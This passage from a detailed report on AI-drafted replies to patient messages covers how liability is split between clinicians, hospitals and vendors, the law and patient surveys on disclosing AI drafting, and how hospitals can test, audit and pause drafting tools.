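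Reed Smith notes that companies cannot exclude this liability by contract, so a disclaimer in a hospital's licence wouldn't protect the vendor from the family's claim. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the patient isn't reduced when someone else contributed to the harm. If the physician failed to read the draft, the family's claim against the vendor would stay the same, although the vendor could then try to recover some of the money from the hospital.

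The patient's argument seems better than the vendor's, though no court has tested it. The vendor's best counter-argument is that the harm came from information, and the directive's recitals state that information as such isn't a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a newspaper with dangerously wrong health advice was not a defective product. But a drafting tool that produces unsafe advice fails at its purpose, whereas the newspaper's paper and ink worked as intended.

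Pinsent Masons reports that Germany's new Product Liability Act covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Software that hospitals were already using by then may stay under the old law until the vendor changes it substantially, and lawyers will probably argue over whether a new model counts as a substantial change. A hospital that builds its own drafting system, as the Mayo Clinic did in the US, could itself be treated as the manufacturer. Covington (2025) expects claims to rise.

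### What regulators and insurers tell clinicians

Regulators and professional bodies have fairly consistently held clinicians responsible for how they use AI. Several US states, through their medical boards or by statute, make the professional ultimately responsible for accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation, according to Medical Economics. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US licensing authorities, took the same view in 2024. In Britain, the General Medical Council applies its ordinary professional standards and holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take with AI. Medicare rules require the person responsible for a patient's care to review and sign entries in the record, with no exception for AI-written text.

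Malpractice insurers treat AI mistakes as a risk for their customers. Indigo's *AI Liability & Medical Malpractice* asks which doctors are "already in the crosshairs". Mello's training slides for a nurses' insurer, *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, begin with a nurse whose hospital has introduced software that scans 60 factors in patients' records every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis. Nurses there used to screen patients themselves at the start of each shift. The example is relevant to drafting because the hospital changed how nurses work, but the nurse is still responsible for the patient.

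One way clinicians can protect themselves is to double-check an AI's results. Bernstein and colleagues found that this improved prospective jurors' view of whether a doctor had met the duty of care. A clinician answering the boy's mother could check the chart, call her and record the call. This would also protect the child, but it would take several minutes that the draft was supposed to save.

### Is it fair to blame the reviewer?

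The argument for holding the physician responsible is that the physician read, or should have read, the mother's message, could open the boy's chart, and could have discarded the draft with one click. *Response to Sun and Colleagues* argues that clinicians remain accountable for AI-generated documents they review, edit and approve, just as they are for documents they write without AI. A physician who signs off a nurse's or trainee's reply is also responsible for it.

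Responsibility also gives clinicians a reason to check. If physicians knew that the vendor would pay for any error in a draft, some would read even less carefully. And a family that has been harmed needs someone who can explain what happened, who is hard to find if the hospital, the vendor and the model's developer each contributed a little to the error.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that reviewers predictably miss errors. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the American Medical Association's argument that physicians shouldn't have to stand between clinical AI and patients when much of its development and use is outside their control. Johns Hopkins researchers, quoted by Bettelheim, wrote in JAMA Health Forum that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology.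 They noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

The workload a hospital sets can make careful review impossible. If the physician has 30 minutes for 41 messages, that is 44 seconds each, too little to read both the mother's message and the draft. The hospital chose that pace and can learn the likely result from published studies. Disciplining this physician won't help the next patient, because another physician under the same pressure would probably miss the same thing.

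Those who favour individual responsibility can reply that clinicians were overworked before AI and were still responsible for careless letters, and that the physician could have spent more time on a vomiting child and less on a refill request. This is a good reply in the boy's case, because the mother's message contained everything the physician needed. It is much weaker when the draft relies on facts the clinician can't easily check. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. A physician may have no way of knowing that the software received the wrong inputs.

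The dispute is partly about two separate issues, compensating the patient and blaming the physician who reviewed the message. The hospital can pay the family and fix its process without disciplining the physician. US law makes the two harder to separate, since an insurer that pays a malpractice claim on behalf of a named physician must report it to a national database that hospitals check when they hire. Physicians therefore have professional as well as financial reasons to resist carrying the liability alone.

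The strongest version of the fairness argument leaves some responsibility with the reviewer. A clinician should be responsible for what a careful reading of the patient's message would have revealed. The hospital should be responsible for whether such a reading was possible, and the vendor for faults that neither could reasonably have detected. On this view, the physician and the hospital would share responsibility in the boy's case. The vendor's share would depend on what it knew about its model's performance on symptoms and whether it told the hospital.

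### Proposals for sharing liability

In October 2026, the AMA published a liability framework that splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticises contract clauses that make hospitals or clinicians indemnify vendors (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It says organisations that require clinicians to use a particular product should be responsible if that product causes harm.

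These proposals would help less with drafted messages than they appear to. Vendors intend clinicians to read and correct drafts, so a physician who approves a draft in eight seconds arguably hasn't used the product as intended and would lose the protection. Most hospitals also make drafts optional, so the rule about required products wouldn't apply, even if a heavy workload leaves clinicians little real choice. The AMA's position is also slightly awkward. In June 2026, it adopted policies calling for AI to assist physicians and remain under their oversight. The more firmly physicians insist on that control, the harder it is to argue that they shouldn't be responsible for the result.

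A law that protected reviewers would need to define what counts as a proper review. It could, for example, protect a clinician who opened the patient's message, had a reasonable amount of time and could see what chart data the model had used. That would give hospitals a reason to provide those conditions. The law could also encourage clinicians to meet the requirements without reviewing the draft carefully, since software can record that someone opened a chart but not that they thought about it.

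*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* favours strict liability shared among the parties, which would spare patients from having to prove fault. But a careful vendor and a careless one would pay much the same unless their shares reflected their conduct. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* addresses this problem by linking liability to traceability, meaning records that show how the AI's output led to the clinical decision. For messages, the log of drafts described earlier would supply these records, and nobody could work out fair shares without it.

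Some companies may accept liability voluntarily. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, said Utah was considering shared liability. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in the state, has bought malpractice insurance. But its software acts more independently than a drafting tool, and vendors have less reason to insure drafts while contracts and courts leave the final decision to the clinician. Anderson also described a standoff between health systems and AI labs over who will be responsible for AI agents.

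Hospitals can change who pays for errors without waiting for new laws, and Mello and Guha advise them to negotiate their licences carefully. A hospital could refuse to indemnify the vendor for faults in the vendor's software, and ask the vendor to cover errors that follow a model change made without notice. A large health system may get such terms. A small clinic that buys whatever its EHR vendor offers probably won't, and its clinicians will carry more of the risk.

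## Should patients be told that AI drafted a message?

Patients act on the messages they receive, often without knowing that AI wrote any part of them. In September 2024, officials at several US health systems that used MyChart's drafting tool acknowledged that they didn't tell patients about it, according to The New York Times' *That message from your doctor?* (2024). In 2026, only 9% of Americans aged 50 and over told AARP, an organisation for older people, that a provider had ever explained that AI was part of their care.

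Most patients want to know if AI drafted a message, and telling them seems to reduce their satisfaction only slightly. The case for telling them is therefore fairly strong, although doing so does little to make a draft safer.

### What patients say they want

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Of those surveyed, 72% said it was extremely or very important that providers tell them when they use AI. Eighty per cent wanted to know if AI explained their lab results, 64% if it ordered a refill and 56% if it scheduled an appointment. Pew didn't ask about replies to messages, which can involve any of these tasks.

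In an AARP survey, 53% of respondents said they would want to know if AI had written or helped to write a message from their doctor's office, while nine in ten agreed that patients should have a right to know when AI is used in their care. People seem more likely to support a general right to know than to want to be told about a particular message.

Patients are divided about whether AI would affect their trust. In AARP's survey, 37% said that knowing about AI wouldn't change their overall trust in their provider, 27% said it would lower it, 4% said it would raise it, and 32% said it would depend on the use. In an Australian survey, *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), 42% agreed that they would trust a summary less if they suspected AI had written it, and 25% disagreed. About 91% held clinicians responsible for the accuracy of AI output.

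Growing familiarity with AI hasn't made Americans more comfortable with it so far. In a poll of 1,007 adults for Ohio State University's medical center, 42% were open to AI in their care in 2026, down from 52% in 2024 (Lindell, 2026, *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare*).

### How patients react to a label

Patients can't reliably tell whether a clinician or an AI wrote a reply. *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (Nov, Singh and Mann, 2023) tested 392 US adults on ten real patient questions, each with a reply from either a clinician or ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. The participants knew that five replies came from each source and earned a bonus for correct answers. They correctly identified about 65% of the replies from each source, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had removed two obvious clues by asking ChatGPT to match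 the length of the clinician's reply and deleting its suggestions to consult a provider. At Sutter Health, patient advisers couldn't tell GPT-4's replies from clinicians' for 76% of messages, according to Hu and colleagues.

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how disclosure affects satisfaction. It reports a late 2023 survey of 1,455 members of the patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Members read invented exchanges about a refill, a medication's side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Physicians wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which two physicians checked and barely changed. Each reply carried a label naming AI as the author, a label naming a human, or no label, regardless of who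 had written it.

Participants rated AI-written replies 0.30 points higher than human-written ones on a five-point satisfaction scale. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with labelling it as human-written, and by 0.09 points compared with no label. Participants were satisfied with 78% of the replies labelled as AI-written and 81% of those with no label. The researchers found no evidence that the label's effect depended on who actually wrote the reply or how serious the topic was. An AI reply labelled as such would therefore still score about 0.2 points higher than an unlabelled human reply.

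The participants were volunteers reading about somebody else's problem, and about 80% of those whose education was known had a degree. A patient waiting to hear about their own scan might react more strongly.

Trust may fall more than satisfaction does. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) reused 65 of the Reddit questions from the forum study by Ayers and colleagues. It randomly varied both who wrote each reply and who participants were told had written it, and analysed answers from 1,454 people. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.94 for trust when participants believed a physician had written them and 3.58 when they believed a chatbot had. Empathy ratings fell from 3.65 to 3.30. Correctly labelled ChatGPT replies still earned more trust than correctly labelled physicians' replies (3.12), though the physicians' replies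 were the short forum answers described earlier.

Hu and colleagues also cite a urology study as evidence that patients find a reply more empathetic if it has a human label, but the replies in that study had no labels. In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology* (Robinson, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), five men aged 56 to 82 read 120 replies about an enlarged prostate and guessed whether a person or a chatbot wrote each one. Replies they took for human scored 2.7 out of 5 for tone, and those they took for a chatbot's scored 2.1. The men may have assumed that the kinder replies came from people. Their guesses were right 59% of the time, whereas always answering "human" would have been right 67% of the time.

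Neither Cavalier's nor Ruben's experiment tested the usual situation in a hospital, where AI writes a draft and a named clinician reviews it. Patients might mind that less than a reply from AI alone. Studies outside medicine still suggest that disclosure reduces trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed their use of AI. A clinic that discloses could therefore be trusted less than neighbouring clinics that don't, which is an argument for a rule that applies to all of them.

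### What the law requires

California has the most specific law, AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025. It applies when hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages about a patient's clinical information, meaning information about their health. It doesn't cover administrative matters such as scheduling and billing. Under the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), a covered message must state that generative AI produced it, and the position of this notice depends on the medium:

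- in letters, emails and other occasional messages, prominently at the beginning
- in continuous online chats, on display throughout
- in audio messages, spoken at the start and the end
- in video, on display throughout

The message must also clearly explain how to reach a human provider, staff member or other appropriate person. The state enforces these duties against hospitals and clinics through its existing licensing powers, and the medical boards enforce them against physicians. The statute doesn't mention a right for patients to sue.

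However, none of these requirements applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Since hospitals' own rules already call for this review, nearly every drafted reply in California can go out without a notice.

Legislators added this exemption in June 2024. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) also describes a different rule, apparently left over from an earlier version of the bill, that would have required reviewed messages to carry a notice saying that AI generated them and a human reviewed them. The bill's author, Assemblymember Calderon, was concerned that patients "struggle to understand who they are communicating with". The final law addresses that confusion for chatbots but not for AI-drafted replies that a human has reviewed.

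Rules elsewhere mostly concern conversations with AI. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, as amended in 2025, requires licensed professionals to tell people when they are interacting with generative AI in a high-risk exchange, such as one involving medical advice. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required systems that interact directly with people to disclose that they are AI. Neither rule clearly covers a reply that a clinician has approved and sent.

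Texas law may reach further. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure when a provider uses AI in relation to a patient's care, with no exemption for reviewed text. The disclosure must come by the date of first treatment, except in emergencies. But the Act describes it as telling people that they are interacting with an AI system, so lawyers could argue about whether the requirement covers drafts. If it does, a form at the first visit might be enough to comply.

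### Does California's exemption make sense?

The exemption assumes that a clinician's review makes the notice unnecessary. It gives hospitals that want to avoid notices a reason to keep a clinician involved. But the statute doesn't define "read and reviewed". It doesn't require the clinician to spend a minimum time, open the chart, or document the review. The physician in the earlier example, who approved the stomach-bug reply after eight seconds, could claim the exemption. Even a sincere review is weaker protection than the law implies, since physicians in simulations missed most of the planted errors.

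The exemption is also hard to enforce. A hospital breaks the law if a clinician sends a draft unread and without a notice. In its analysis, the Medical Board expected its enforcement work to come from complaints, but the patient sees an ordinary reply with a clinician's name on it and has no reason to complain. Only the hospital's time stamps and log of drafts could reveal the violation, and the statute doesn't require hospitals to keep or check them.

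The exemption covers reviewers licensed or certified under California's rules for health professions, which probably excludes most medical assistants. A reply containing clinical information would therefore need a notice if a medical assistant approved the draft, but not if a nurse did. A clinic that lets both groups use drafts has to build this distinction into its software.

Legislators could require a short notice on every reply that began as an AI draft, whether or not anyone reviewed it. This would be simpler than narrowing the exemption to drafts that the clinician has substantially changed, which would encourage cosmetic edits.

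### The arguments for and against

The main argument for telling patients that AI drafted a message, even when a clinician has reviewed it, is honesty. In the Duke study, replies with no label scored about the same as replies labelled as human. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human wrote a message unless told otherwise. If so, a hospital that doesn't disclose AI drafting leaves patients with a false belief about who wrote the message.

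Cavalier and colleagues also argue that the source of medical information is relevant to a patient's care, and that hiding it would add to the power clinicians already have over patients. Telling patients that AI helped might also make them quicker to question errors, such as a reference to a drug they don't take, though none of these studies tested this.

The argument against telling patients is that AI is one tool among many. UC San Diego's AI committee debated whether it needed a notice at all, since clinicians already use other documentation shortcuts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*. In the focus-group study *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, one participant asked whether surgeons should need permission for each type of suture. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI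 Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said of the physician's AI, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me," but another wanted to know when AI had influenced the physician's opinion.

The comparison with sutures is weak, because patients don't take a suture to be the doctor's own words. Template text is a better comparison, but someone at the clinic wrote the template in advance, and the template doesn't make new claims about the patient.

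A more serious objection is that a notice could alarm patients needlessly. If it makes a patient doubt correct advice to go to the emergency department, it could do harm. The Duke results suggest that most patients would stay satisfied, but they don't show whether patients would follow the advice. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a commentary from November 2026, notes that none of the studies in the review it discusses measured trust directly. It recommends tracking whether patients follow advice, ask more questions or seek care elsewhere after an AI-drafted message.

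Patients may also stop reading the notices. Ruben and colleagues excluded people who couldn't correctly say who they had been told wrote the reply, along with people who failed other checks. That left 246 and 230 people in the two groups told that a chatbot wrote the reply, and 503 and 475 in the two told that a physician did. If the groups started out equal in size, many people missed or disbelieved the chatbot label, even though the researchers were paying them to read carefully. A busy patient would probably read the same line at the bottom of every message less carefully.

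These objections are good reasons to keep notices short and not to count them as a safety measure. But they don't justify leaving patients with a false impression, especially when software can add the notice automatically and the measured loss of satisfaction is small.

A notice tells patients that AI drafted a message but doesn't ask for their consent. In Pew's survey, 63% wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care, and 21% were comfortable with the say they had. A patient who learns about the AI at the end of a reply can't refuse it for that message. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a focus-group participant who discussed portal messages wanted to know beforehand and have time to think about it. Hospitals could mention AI drafting on the screen where patients write their messages and let them opt out there. The screen should also say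 that opting out might mean a slower reply.

### What hospitals actually write

Hospitals have made very different choices about disclosure, and as of August 2026 no professional standard was widely accepted, according to *Patients want a say over AI in their care* (Becker's Physician Leadership). UC San Diego has included a notice in AI-drafted messages since it began using them in spring 2023. The early notice said the message was "generated automatically in a secure environment" and then reviewed and edited by the care team, according to *Why UC San Diego Health is piloting Epic, Microsoft’s AI integration* (Becker's Hospital Review). The later version reads "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name. *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale, 2025) asked professional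 organisations to write national guidelines, since hundreds of institutions had adopted the same tool without any.

California law doesn't require UC San Diego to tell patients that AI drafted a message. Stanford (also in California), NYU Langone and the University of Wisconsin's hospitals were not telling patients in 2024, according to MHA Online's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors*.

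One Colorado health system adds a notice to AI-drafted messages, but doctors can delete it, according to Medical Xpress (2024). A 70-year-old patient there thought the message about his neck pain sounded exactly like his doctor. He was glad of the notice and apparently would never have guessed otherwise. If doctors can delete the notice, patients can't tell from its absence whether AI drafted a message.

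Some organisations rely on a general web page to tell patients about AI. UI Health's *Automatically Generated Messages in MyChart* explains that the Chicago health system is exploring AI tools "in a safe and controlled manner", but does not specify which messages they help to write. Christ Community Health Services' *Patient Notice* is more specific and lets patients ask staff not to use AI during a visit. It also promises that licensed professionals carefully review everything the tools produce, though most hospitals could not prove that they do this.

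Duke asked patients to rank five versions of the disclosure. The shortest, "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools," was the most popular, with 33% of 893 respondents ranking it first, and Duke planned to adopt it. Patients may like it because it tells them so little. It doesn't mention AI, and "automated tools" could mean a spell checker. It also names the doctor as the writer, which is untrue if the doctor sent the draft unchanged.

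UC San Diego's wording has a similar problem, because "reviewed and edited" is false when the clinician changed nothing. Software could avoid this by including "edited" only when its log shows that the clinician altered the text. It can't detect whether the clinician read the draft, so the accuracy of "reviewed" will always depend on the clinician's honesty.

A better notice might read: "AI drafted this reply. Nurse Lee reviewed it before sending." It could end with a number to call and a link to an explanation of what the AI had access to. The link would give more detail to patients who want it without lengthening the notice for the rest. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, most participants preferred a detailed notice to a single line, and 8 of the 11 who preferred the single line suggested adding a way to see the details.

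## How should a hospital test and monitor drafting?

A hospital can find out whether AI drafts are good enough to send only by testing the tool on its own messages. Many hospitals skip this kind of testing for AI in general. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), 61% of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked it for bias.

A hospital can test in stages, starting where a mistake can't reach a patient. It would begin with a set of past messages, then move to a sandbox, silent testing on live messages, a limited pilot, wider use and continued audit. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) recommends much the same order. (CHAI, the Coalition for Health AI, has health systems, companies and patient groups as members.)

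### Before staff see any drafts

The test set should pair each past message with the patient's chart as it stood when the message arrived. If the chart includes later notes, the model can copy the clinician's eventual answer and will look better than it is. Results from other hospitals are a poor substitute for local testing. *Evaluation and Monitoring*, an online handbook, warns that a model validated only at academic medical centers may do badly at a safety-net hospital with a different mix of patients.

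The hospital should test drafting on a random sample of patient messages to estimate how often errors occur. It also needs a separate set of hard cases, such as urgent symptoms described casually, a parent writing from a teenager's account, or an old medication list. Clinicians should write down what a safe reply must contain before they see the draft, so that the draft doesn't influence them.

A sandbox is a test environment, cut off from the live EHR, where staff can try prompts and models without affecting patients. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Johns Hopkins. The team ran GPT-4.1 on 6,941 requests for medical advice from 497 older patients' accounts, a set chosen for its relevance to dementia. The model identified who had written each message, sorted it, judged its urgency and drafted a reply. This took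 about five seconds and cost at most 4.4 cents per message.

Sandbox testing revealed several faults with little effort. The model sometimes mistook a patient who mentioned a spouse for a carer writing on the patient's behalf, and some drafts were long and generic and missed the patient's concern. Clinicians and others who tried the system wanted more information about each patient to judge the drafts.

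Software also masked names, dates and other identifiers before the model received a message. In a check, it missed four of 82 real identifiers, so the researchers still treated every message as confidential. It also sometimes masked medication names, which may have made the drafts worse than they would be in live use.

Gleason and colleagues tested whether the system worked but did not measure its accuracy. Their sandbox held no demographic data, so they couldn't compare patient groups. A sandbox test cannot show how drafts affect staff or turnaround time.

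Silent testing shows whether the prompt fetches the right data from the real EHR and how the model handles messages nobody thought to include in the test set. Clinicians reply as usual, so reviewers can compare their replies with the drafts. Reviewers should make the comparison within a day or so, because they will sometimes find that a clinician's reply missed something urgent, and someone will have to call the patient. Silent testing can't show how clinicians will use the drafts.

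### How many drafts does a test need?

Suppose a proportion p of drafts contain a serious error. The chance that n randomly chosen drafts contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a sample of n drafts contains no serious errors, the 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

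After 300 drafts with no serious errors, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean drafts, or about 4,700 drafts in total if one has a serious error. Even a tool with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a 26% chance of making at least one serious error in 3,000 drafts.

The calculation assumes that reviewers spot every serious error. If they catch only a third, as physicians did in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, then finding no serious errors in 3,000 drafts is compatible with a true rate of 3 in 1,000. The limit also covers all types of message combined. If 150 of the 3,000 drafts (5%) are about new symptoms, the upper limit for those alone is 2%, so it makes sense to review far more drafts about symptoms than about parking.

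Emory could collect 3,000 messages in a day, but a practice with 1,500 patients would need nearly ten months. Small clinics will have to pool their results or rely on those of a larger organisation that uses the same model and prompt. The main demand is on clinicians' time. At two minutes per draft, including a look at the chart, reviewing 3,000 drafts would take 100 hours.

### Grading errors by harm

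UC Davis Health developed a quick way to grade AI-written text when 31 physicians tried an AI scribe in July and August 2024. According to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, they graded 356 of the 7,545 notes it drafted, usually on the day of the visit. They looked for four types of error:

- accidental inclusion, where the note wrongly included something said in the visit or attributed it to the wrong person
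- accidental omission of something the physician would have put in the note
- hallucination, where the note contained something nobody had said
- bias that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients

The physician then rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). For example, reporting an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram scored 2, and telling a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan, scored 4.

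Omissions were the most common error, occurring in 18% of notes, followed by hallucinations (11.5%) and accidental inclusions (9.3%). Nineteen notes (5.3%) contained an error rated 4 or 5, so the true rate was probably between 3% and 8%. Entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds.

The researchers also combined the ratings into a quality score out of 4. The score is less useful for safety, because a note with one error of the worst kind could still score 3. Hospitals should instead report the number of errors at each level of harm.

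For messages, the form would need separate categories for misjudged urgency and for promising something that nobody has done. Someone grading a reply also has to open the chart, because they can't rely on remembering a visit as a physician grading a visit note can. The UC Davis physicians volunteered to grade notes from their own visits, and most graded fewer than the 20 requested. A hospital could instead give a few clinicians paid time to grade replies to their colleagues' patients.

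Graders will miss some errors too. The hospital can estimate how many by planting known errors among the drafts they grade. If graders catch 60% of the planted errors and find six serious errors in 1,000 real drafts, the true number is probably closer to ten, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

Letters and discharge documents need their own tests. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) cites a Japanese hospital where AI cut the median time for a rehabilitation discharge summary from 23 minutes to 10, but 9 of the 11 summaries that staff checked for safety contained at least one error. For discharge summaries, CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends a nine-item questionnaire on note quality. The UC Davis form draws on the same questionnaire but seems better for a safety test because it is shorter and asks about harm.

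### Using a model to check drafts

Since clinicians can't read thousands of drafts every week, a hospital might use a second model to look for errors. Chen and colleagues built the Stanford checker described earlier, which they call Retrieval-Augmented Error Checking (RAEC).

Physicians and researchers first listed 37 types of possible error. OpenAI's o3-mini then labelled 1,000 real exchanges, suggesting a new type when none of the existing ones fitted. A physician reviewed and reorganised the results. The final list has 59 types of error in five groups: clinical reasoning, communication and readability, accessibility, bias and stigma, and privacy and security.

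RAEC then checks a draft in three steps:

1. It searches an archive of about 147,000 exchanges for up to five that are similar to the new one. Software represents each message as a list of 768 numbers, so that messages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The search filters by physician, department and specialty, and then ranks the remaining messages by similarity.
2. A model receives the new message, the draft, chart information such as the last note, and the similar exchanges with the clinicians' replies. It decides whether the draft contains an error and explains why.
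3. If it finds one, the model chooses from the 59 types and gives its confidence and reasons.

The past replies give the model examples of how Stanford's clinicians handle similar requests. A physician found the retrieved examples helpful about 86% of the time.

To test RAEC, a physician labelled the errors in 100 drafts. RAEC's labels matched the physician's exactly for 50 drafts, compared with 33 when the model had no past exchanges. A draft also counted as a match when neither the physician nor the model found an error. The physician found no errors in 43 drafts, so a checker that never flagged anything would have matched on those 43, only seven fewer than RAEC.

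RAEC missed over 40% of the errors that the physician marked and raised 75 false alarms. It reported privacy problems in seven drafts, while the physician found none. It flagged communication problems in 32 drafts, twice as many as the physician, often because it labeled clear instructions ambiguous. It was also poor at detecting when a draft broke a clinic's own rules, some of them unwritten.

RAEC flagged 307 of a larger set of 1,570 drafts, or about one in five. At that rate, it would flag about 3,200 drafts a day at Emory if every message had a draft. Clinicians who see many false warnings will probably start to ignore them.

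The main weakness of using one model to judge another is that both can be wrong for the same reason, as several models were about the PSA interval. If the drafting model and the checker receive the same out-of-date medication list, the checker cannot detect the mistake. RAEC also uses clinicians' past replies as a guide, so it may accept a draft that leaves out a warning clinicians usually leave out. It was slightly more likely to flag drafts as too short or lacking in empathy when it had past replies to compare, perhaps because it was picking up clinicians' style.

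The physician's labels are also an imperfect standard, because they came from one person and the NYU physicians who rated drafts barely agreed with each other. Some of RAEC's false alarms may have been real errors that the physician missed.

A checker like this could help a hospital decide which drafts people should read first, but people would still need to read a random sample of the others. RAEC flagged only 36 of the 100 drafts, so a hospital that read only those would have missed at least 21 of the 57 faulty ones. The hospital should also retest the checker whenever its model changes. Otherwise, a fall in reported errors could mean that the checker had become worse at finding them.

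### The limited pilot

In a pilot, clinicians see the drafts and patients receive the replies. This is the first stage that shows how clinicians edit real drafts, how long they take and which errors they miss. The participants are often volunteers, who may be keener on the tool or more careful than their colleagues.

A pilot is usually too small to show that serious harm is rare. Suppose 30 clinicians each answer 20 messages a day for 40 working days and start a fifth of their replies from an AI draft. That makes 4,800 replies. If one draft in 1,000 contained a serious error and clinicians missed two-thirds of those errors, about three faulty replies would reach patients. If none of them caused obvious harm, the pilot would look like a success.

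The hospital should therefore audit the replies that clinicians send during the pilot, without waiting for complaints. A random sample of 500 would have only about a 28% chance of including any of the three faulty replies. The hospital would do better to read every drafted reply about new symptoms and a smaller sample of the rest.

Wang and Wang suggest setting three kinds of threshold before a pilot begins. A stop rule, once triggered, suspends the tool even if its average results are good. A progression criterion is a minimum standard for wider use, and a value target compares the tool with the current way of working. Each needs a fixed denominator, such as all eligible messages, and the hospital should separately record when the tool was unavailable and when staff chose not to use it. Wang and Wang acknowledge that nobody has tested this scheme.

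They also caution against assuming that a better process improves patients' health. In one randomised trial they cite, AI helped hospitals raise compliance with a standard for sepsis care from 70.1% to 82.9%, but the researchers detected no change in intensive care admissions or deaths. Faster or kinder replies might also leave patients' health unchanged, so a hospital that claims health benefits should measure them.

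A hospital can expand drafting one department or type of message at a time. For example, it might use drafts about refills more widely while keeping drafts about symptoms in the pilot.

### What to monitor in daily use

A hospital can easily count the drafts that clinicians send unedited, but a high share can mean either that the drafts are good or that clinicians are reviewing them superficially. The UC Davis researchers recommend tracking the share of notes that physicians leave unedited and the share they edit heavily, since a change in either could be an early sign that physicians are reviewing differently.

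Reading time is most informative when it is too short for the clinician to have read the draft.

A hospital can measure review most directly by planting errors in drafts, because it then knows what the clinician should have caught. About 100 planted drafts would be enough to estimate a department's miss rate to within ten percentage points. Clinicians who make few edits but catch most of the planted errors are probably getting good drafts, while those who make few edits and miss most of the errors are probably skimming.

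Complaints and incident reports will reveal only some of the harm. Patients who don't know that AI drafted a reply can't mention it, and staff may record a bad reply as an ordinary communication error. Incident forms should include a field for whether the message began as an AI draft, so that investigators can find the draft in the log. The hospital can also look for patients who wrote again, called or visited an emergency department within a few days of a drafted reply, and have a clinician read those exchanges.

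A dangerous type of error could be too rare for any one hospital to recognise. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Pooled reports could show, for example, that several hospitals had seen the same fault after a vendor's update.

Hospitals should also compare error rates between groups of patients. Wang and Wang judged that none of the 17 studies in their review assessed equity. If a group makes up 5% of patients, a random sample of 1,000 drafts will include about 50 for that group. Even if all 50 contain no errors, the group's error rate could be as high as 6%. The hospital therefore needs to sample more drafts for groups it is concerned about, such as patients with limited English or older people whose relatives write for them. It should also compare how often each group's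 messages get a draft and how long each group waits for a reply.

After a change of model or prompt, the hospital can no longer rely on its old test results. Before the change goes live, staff can run both versions on the same messages, several times each because the wording varies between runs, and have clinicians compare them. Adding even one sentence to the prompt can matter, as with the missing suicide helpline in the test by Baxter and colleagues. The comparison should include every serious error the hospital has found, as well as some messages that staff didn't use when revising the prompt, because the new prompt could work well only on familiar messages.

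### Who can switch the tool off

Someone needs to be able to stop the drafts without waiting for a committee to meet. Wang and Wang recommend giving named officers the power to pause use, while a governance body sets the terms for investigating and restarting. The officers could be the heads of patient safety and clinical informatics, with deputies to cover nights and weekends. They should be able to switch off drafting for a single message type or department, so that a dangerous draft about a child's symptoms doesn't also stop drafts about parking.

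Wang and Wang give three examples of events that could trigger a stop rule:

- a statement about the wrong patient that reaches a signed discharge summary
- identifiable data leaving the approved system
- a message going out without the required human approval

Low use would not be a reason to stop if these safeguards were working.

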